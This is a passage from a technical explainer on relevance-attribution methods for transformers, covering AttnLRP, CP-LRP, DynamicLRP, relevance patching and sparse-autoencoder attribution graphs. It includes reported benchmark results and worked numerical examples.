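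The remaining 0.5 acts like a hidden bias. If we subtract it and use [f(z) − f(0)]/z, the terms get 0.25 and about −0.25. This is DeepLIFT's Rescale factor for a unit whose pre-activation is zero at the reference. The SiLU and GELU don't need this correction, since their ratios approach 1/2 at zero. Arras and colleagues point out that both functions output zero at zero, so software can pass no relevance through a unit whose pre-activation is exactly zero.

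### What a transformer adds

A transformer represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a list of numbers and updates the list layer by layer. An attention layer passes information between tokens. It scores every pair of tokens by multiplying two lists, the query and the key. A softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the layer uses these weights to average a third set of lists, the values. Ordinary layers of units, called MLPs, sit between the attention layers. Many recent models use gated MLPs, which multiply the output of a SiLU by the output of another unit. Normalisation layers rescale each token's list to a standard size.

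Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, proposed a rule for each of these operations.

| Operation | AttnLRP's rule |
|---|---|
| Activation function | Pass relevance on unchanged |
| Product of two units | Give half to each |
| Normalisation | Treat the divisor as a constant and pass relevance on unchanged |
| Softmax | Use gradient × input, and leave the rest to a hidden bias |

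Giving each of the two factors half of the product's attribution prevents the double-counting described in the section on totals. This split also matches the Shapley value with a zero reference, since setting either factor to zero makes the whole product zero.

The rule for normalisation is necessary because attributions computed with the ordinary gradient nearly cancel there. Suppose a layer divides the list (3, 4) by its length, 5, to get (0.6, 0.8). Doubling both inputs would leave the result unchanged, so the gradient × input attributions for the 0.6, which are 0.384 for the first input and −0.384 for the second, add up to zero. If we treat the 5 as a constant, the first input gets the whole 0.6.

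The softmax resembles the sigmoid in that its output isn't zero when its inputs are. With N scores of zero, every weight is 1/N. Achtibat and colleagues therefore let a hidden bias absorb part of the relevance. If xᵢ is a score, sᵢ its softmax weight and Rᵢ the relevance arriving at that weight, the score receives

xᵢ × (Rᵢ − sᵢ Σⱼ Rⱼ)

Scores of 1 and 0 give weights of 0.73 and 0.27. If a relevance of 1 arrives at the first weight, the first score receives 0.27 and the hidden bias absorbs 0.73. A weakness of this rule is that adding 5 to both scores leaves the weights unchanged but changes the scores' relevance from 0.27 and 0 to 1.61 and −1.34.

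*XAI for Transformers* proposed an earlier version of LRP for transformers, often called CP-LRP. It avoids propagating relevance through the softmax by treating the attention weights as constants. All the relevance then goes to the values, so the result can't show why the model attended to one token rather than another.

### How AttnLRP performed

Achtibat and colleagues removed parts of the input in order of relevance, once starting with the most relevant and once with the least. They measured the area between the two output curves; a larger area means better attributions. They tested the image classifier ViT-B-16. They also tested Llama 2 7B on film reviews and on predicting the next word of Wikipedia text.

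| Method | Images | Film reviews | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.54 | 1.23 | 4.05 |
| CP-LRP | 2.53 | 1.72 | 7.85 |
| AttnLRP | 6.19 | 2.50 | 10.93 |

The image result is weak evidence about the attention rules, because AttnLRP used the γ-rule in its linear layers and this version of CP-LRP used the ε-rule. CP-LRP scored 6.06 with the γ-rule. Both methods used the ε-rule on the language model, so that comparison is a better test of the new rules.

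In a question-answering test, the most relevant token should lie inside the correct answer. On Mixtral 8x7B, which has gated layers and an additional softmax that chooses between groups of units, AttnLRP placed it there 96% of the time and CP-LRP 50%. On Flan-T5-XL, which Achtibat and colleagues describe as having only standard attention layers, AttnLRP did so 94% of the time and CP-LRP 91%.

AttnLRP also assigns relevance to hidden units. For a prompt about where ice bears live, which the model Phi-1.5 completed with "Arctic", one of the most relevant units responded to text about cold. Achtibat and colleagues switched it off and amplified a unit associated with sweets, and the model then placed the bears in a candy store. The two changes together altered the answer, but one example doesn't show how reliably AttnLRP finds such units.

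### Finding the subject of a verb

In 2025 Arras and colleagues compared the methods on nearly 29,000 Wikipedia sentences in which a language model had to choose between the singular and plural forms of a verb. Each sentence had at least one noun of the wrong number between the subject and the verb. They used each method to explain the difference between the two verb forms' scores and checked whether either of the two most relevant tokens belonged to the subject.

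| Method | BERT-base | GPT-2 small | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| Gradient × input | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.37 |
| Gradient (size only) | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.28 |
| LRP, attention weights constant | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| AttnLRP | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| ALTI-Logit | – | 0.87 | 0.69 |

ALTI-Logit follows contributions through the attention layers but not through the MLPs. It did best on GPT-2, while AttnLRP did best on Llama, and the results were the same for larger models in both families. Arras and colleagues couldn't explain the difference between the families.

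Gradient × input did no better than chance on GPT-2 small, where LRP scored 0.74. On a plain ReLU network, the two methods would give identical attributions. The activation function is only one reason for the difference, because this version of LRP also treats the attention weights and the normalisation divisors as constants.

The test assumes that the model relies on the subject. This is plausible because Arras and colleagues scored only sentences where the model chose the right verb form, but another word can also show whether the verb should be singular or plural. Their measure of signs also assumed that relevance should be positive on the subject and zero or negative elsewhere. LRP, AttnLRP and ALTI-Logit all did worse than random on it, which suggests that this assumption was too strong.

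### Removing one token at a time

You, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, criticised AttnLRP's rules for products and the softmax. Their first objection is that the result of halving depends on the order of multiplication. For example, the product x₁x₂x₃ is 24 at (2, 3, 4).

| Order of calculation | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (x₁x₂)x₃ | 6 | 6 | 12 |
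| x₁(x₂x₃) | 12 | 6 | 6 |

The function is the same, so the rule violates implementation invariance. Dividing the relevance among all three at once would give each factor 8, which is also its Shapley value with a zero reference.

You and colleagues then built two small attention networks without a softmax, using the same weights but multiplying the query, key and value matrices in different orders. Both classified handwritten digits with 85% accuracy. The AttnLRP attributions for the two networks had a correlation of only 0.79, while those from integrated gradients were identical. In a standard transformer, the softmax comes between the two multiplications and fixes their order, so this ambiguity doesn't arise. The example still shows that the halves depend on how a calculation is written and not only on its result.

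Their second experiment used BERT-base, fine-tuned to classify film reviews from the SST and IMDB datasets. They hid one token at a time, recorded the change in the output, and correlated these changes with the attributions. They also ran a removal test like Achtibat and colleagues', where a higher score is again better.

| Method | SST: correlation | SST: removal | IMDB: correlation | IMDB: removal |
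|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out itself | 1 | 0.78 | 1 | 3.14 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |

Stopping propagation at the softmax more than doubled the correlation on SST. Most of the improvement came from the middle and later layers. You et al. suggest that the linear approximation fails when the scores are large but similar. The attention weights are then nearly equal, and the local slope doesn't measure how much removing one token would change them.

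The improvement on IMDB was negligible, possibly because longer reviews contain more tokens that carry the same information. Leave-one-out also measures importance poorly when either of two words would make a review positive by itself, as with the two inputs of the saturated network in the section on DeepLIFT. On IMDB, both LRP methods did about twice as well as leave-one-out in the removal test, where many tokens are removed together. So the higher correlation shows that CP-LRP better predicts the effect of removing a single token, at least on SST, but not that it is more faithful in general.

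### One rule for each elementary operation

Most LRP software has a separate rule for each type of layer, so a new architecture often requires new code. *Always Keep Your Promises* (Lee and Millan Arias, 2025) instead gives rules for 47 elementary operations, such as addition and matrix multiplication. Its program, DynamicLRP, applies these rules to the graph of operations that PyTorch already records for computing gradients.

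PyTorch stores only the values it needs to compute gradients. The derivative of a + b is 1 with respect to both a and b, so PyTorch stores neither, but LRP needs both to divide relevance between them. DynamicLRP postpones the division and continues down the graph until it finds stored values from which it can recompute a and b. It then completes the division and the steps that depended on it.

The 47 rules covered 31,440 of 31,465 operations in 15 models, including image classifiers, language models, a speech recogniser and Mamba, a language model that doesn't use attention. In a removal test on ViT-B-16, DynamicLRP and AttnLRP both scored 1.46. DynamicLRP processed 9.7 images per second against AttnLRP's 6.0, but used more memory. On the older image classifier VGG16, it scored 1.77 against 1.69 for Zennit, an established LRP toolbox. In question answering, the token it rated most relevant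 was in the correct answer 93.7% of the time for RoBERTa-large and 95.1% for Flan-T5-large.

An operation is covered if a rule exists for it, even if the rule is a poor one. For additions, Lee and Millan Arias suggest the proportional absolute-value rule, which ignores signs. For the image transformer, they adjusted their settings to resemble AttnLRP's. The program removes much of the coding, but the user still has to choose rules.

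### Relevance patching

Researchers also use these methods to find a circuit, a small set of components inside a language model that produces a particular behaviour. The most direct test of a component is activation patching, in which they run the model on two prompts, copy the component's activation from the second run into the first, and measure how the output changes. This requires a separate run for each component. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once by multiplying the change in each activation by the gradient of the output with respect to that activation.

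Relevance patching (*RelP*; Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) replaces the gradient in attribution patching with LRP's backward factor. Both methods need two forward passes and one backward pass. RelP treats attention weights and normalisation divisors as constants, and uses the halving rule for gates.

A single SiLU shows why this can help. If a patch changes its pre-activation from 1 to 0, its output falls by 0.73. The gradient predicts a fall of 0.93, but LRP's factor predicts exactly 0.73 because f(z)/z is the average slope between zero and z. If the patch raises the pre-activation from −1 to 3, the output rises by 3.13. The gradient predicts a rise of 0.29 and LRP's factor predicts 1.08, which is closer but still far too low. DeepLIFT's Rescale factor would be exact for this unit because it uses both the original and patched values.

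Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested RelP on eight models with up to 7 billion parameters. The models completed sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other, using 100 pairs of prompts with the names swapped. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation with activation patching was 0.956 for RelP and 0.006 for attribution patching. The improvement was smaller for attention outputs. Since RelP changes several rules at once, these correlations don't show how much of the improvement comes from the activation function. Normalisation is probably important too, because it makes a linear approximation unreliable for large activations.

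*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) applies RelP to individual MLP units in Llama 3.1 8B. It holds σ(z) constant at each SiLU, the shortcut described in the section on LRP. On a verb agreement task, keeping about 200 units and setting the other MLP units to their average values preserved nearly all of the model's preference for the right verb. RelP found smaller circuits than integrated gradients and needed one backward pass instead of ten.

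More than one circuit can pass such a test. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) compared RelP with a version of attribution patching based on integrated gradients, using five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters and six tasks with 1,000 examples each. The rank correlation between the two methods' scores for attention heads and MLPs was only 0.36.

Each task's circuit consisted of the components that ranked in the top 10% for at least half of the examples. The two methods' circuits for the same task shared 23% of the components that appeared in either. By the same measure, the integrated gradients circuits for two different tasks shared 56%. The choice of method therefore affected the circuit more than the choice of task. For most tasks, removing either method's circuit hurt performance more than removing random components, so this test doesn't show which circuit is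 the better description.

### Gates in sparse autoencoders and transcoders

Most recent language models don't use ReLUs, but the tools for studying them often do. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that represents a model's activations as a sum of a few features chosen from thousands. Its encoder computes a score for every feature, and a gate, traditionally a ReLU, sets most scores to zero. A transcoder has a similar structure but is trained to reproduce an MLP's output from its input, so it can replace the MLP's smooth activation functions with ReLU-type gates.

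The three common gates are ReLU, which selects every positive score, JumpReLU, which selects each score above a threshold set for that feature, and TopK, which selects the k largest positive scores. All three pass the selected scores on unchanged. If we hold the selection fixed, f(z)/z and the slope are both 1 for a selected feature and 0 for the rest, so LRP-0 and the gradient also agree at these gates.

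Attribution graphs, like those in circuit tracing, rely on this fixed selection, so they miss any feature that an intervention switches on or off. With a ReLU, a feature that has just become active has a value near zero, so the error starts small. With the other gates, a feature's value jumps when it switches on or off. Suppose a TopK gate keeps the two highest of the scores 5, 3 and 2.9, and an intervention lowers the 3 to 2.8. The second feature's value then drops from 3 to 0 and the third's jumps from 0 to 2.9, but the graph predicts only that the second falls by 0.2.

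*Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) measured how often this happens in small language models from the Pythia family. The experiments set one feature to zero and recorded the changes in the sparse autoencoder at the next layer.

| Gate | Interventions that changed the selection | Share of the squared change due to features that switched |
|---|---|---|
| TopK (five pairs of autoencoders) | 74–89% | 73–84% |
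| ReLU (one pair) | 69% | 5% |

Selections changed almost as often with the ReLU, but the changes had much smaller effects. Milder interventions changed selections less often. Reducing a feature by 10% changed the TopK selection in 19–25% of cases.

Li's alternative, the margin graph, adds the predicted change to every feature's score, including the unselected ones, and then applies the gate again. For one pair of TopK autoencoders, this reduced the median error from 74% to 12% of the size of the true change. But running the model again gives the exact answer, and was faster for the numbers of interventions that Li timed.

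Predicting the features better also didn't help predict the model's behavior. When Li wrote the predicted features back into the language model, the margin graph predicted the change in the model's preference between verb forms less accurately than the ordinary graph did. Features that switched on or off changed the reconstructed activations more than the intervention changed the model itself, because their jumps come from the autoencoder's gate, which the language model doesn't have.
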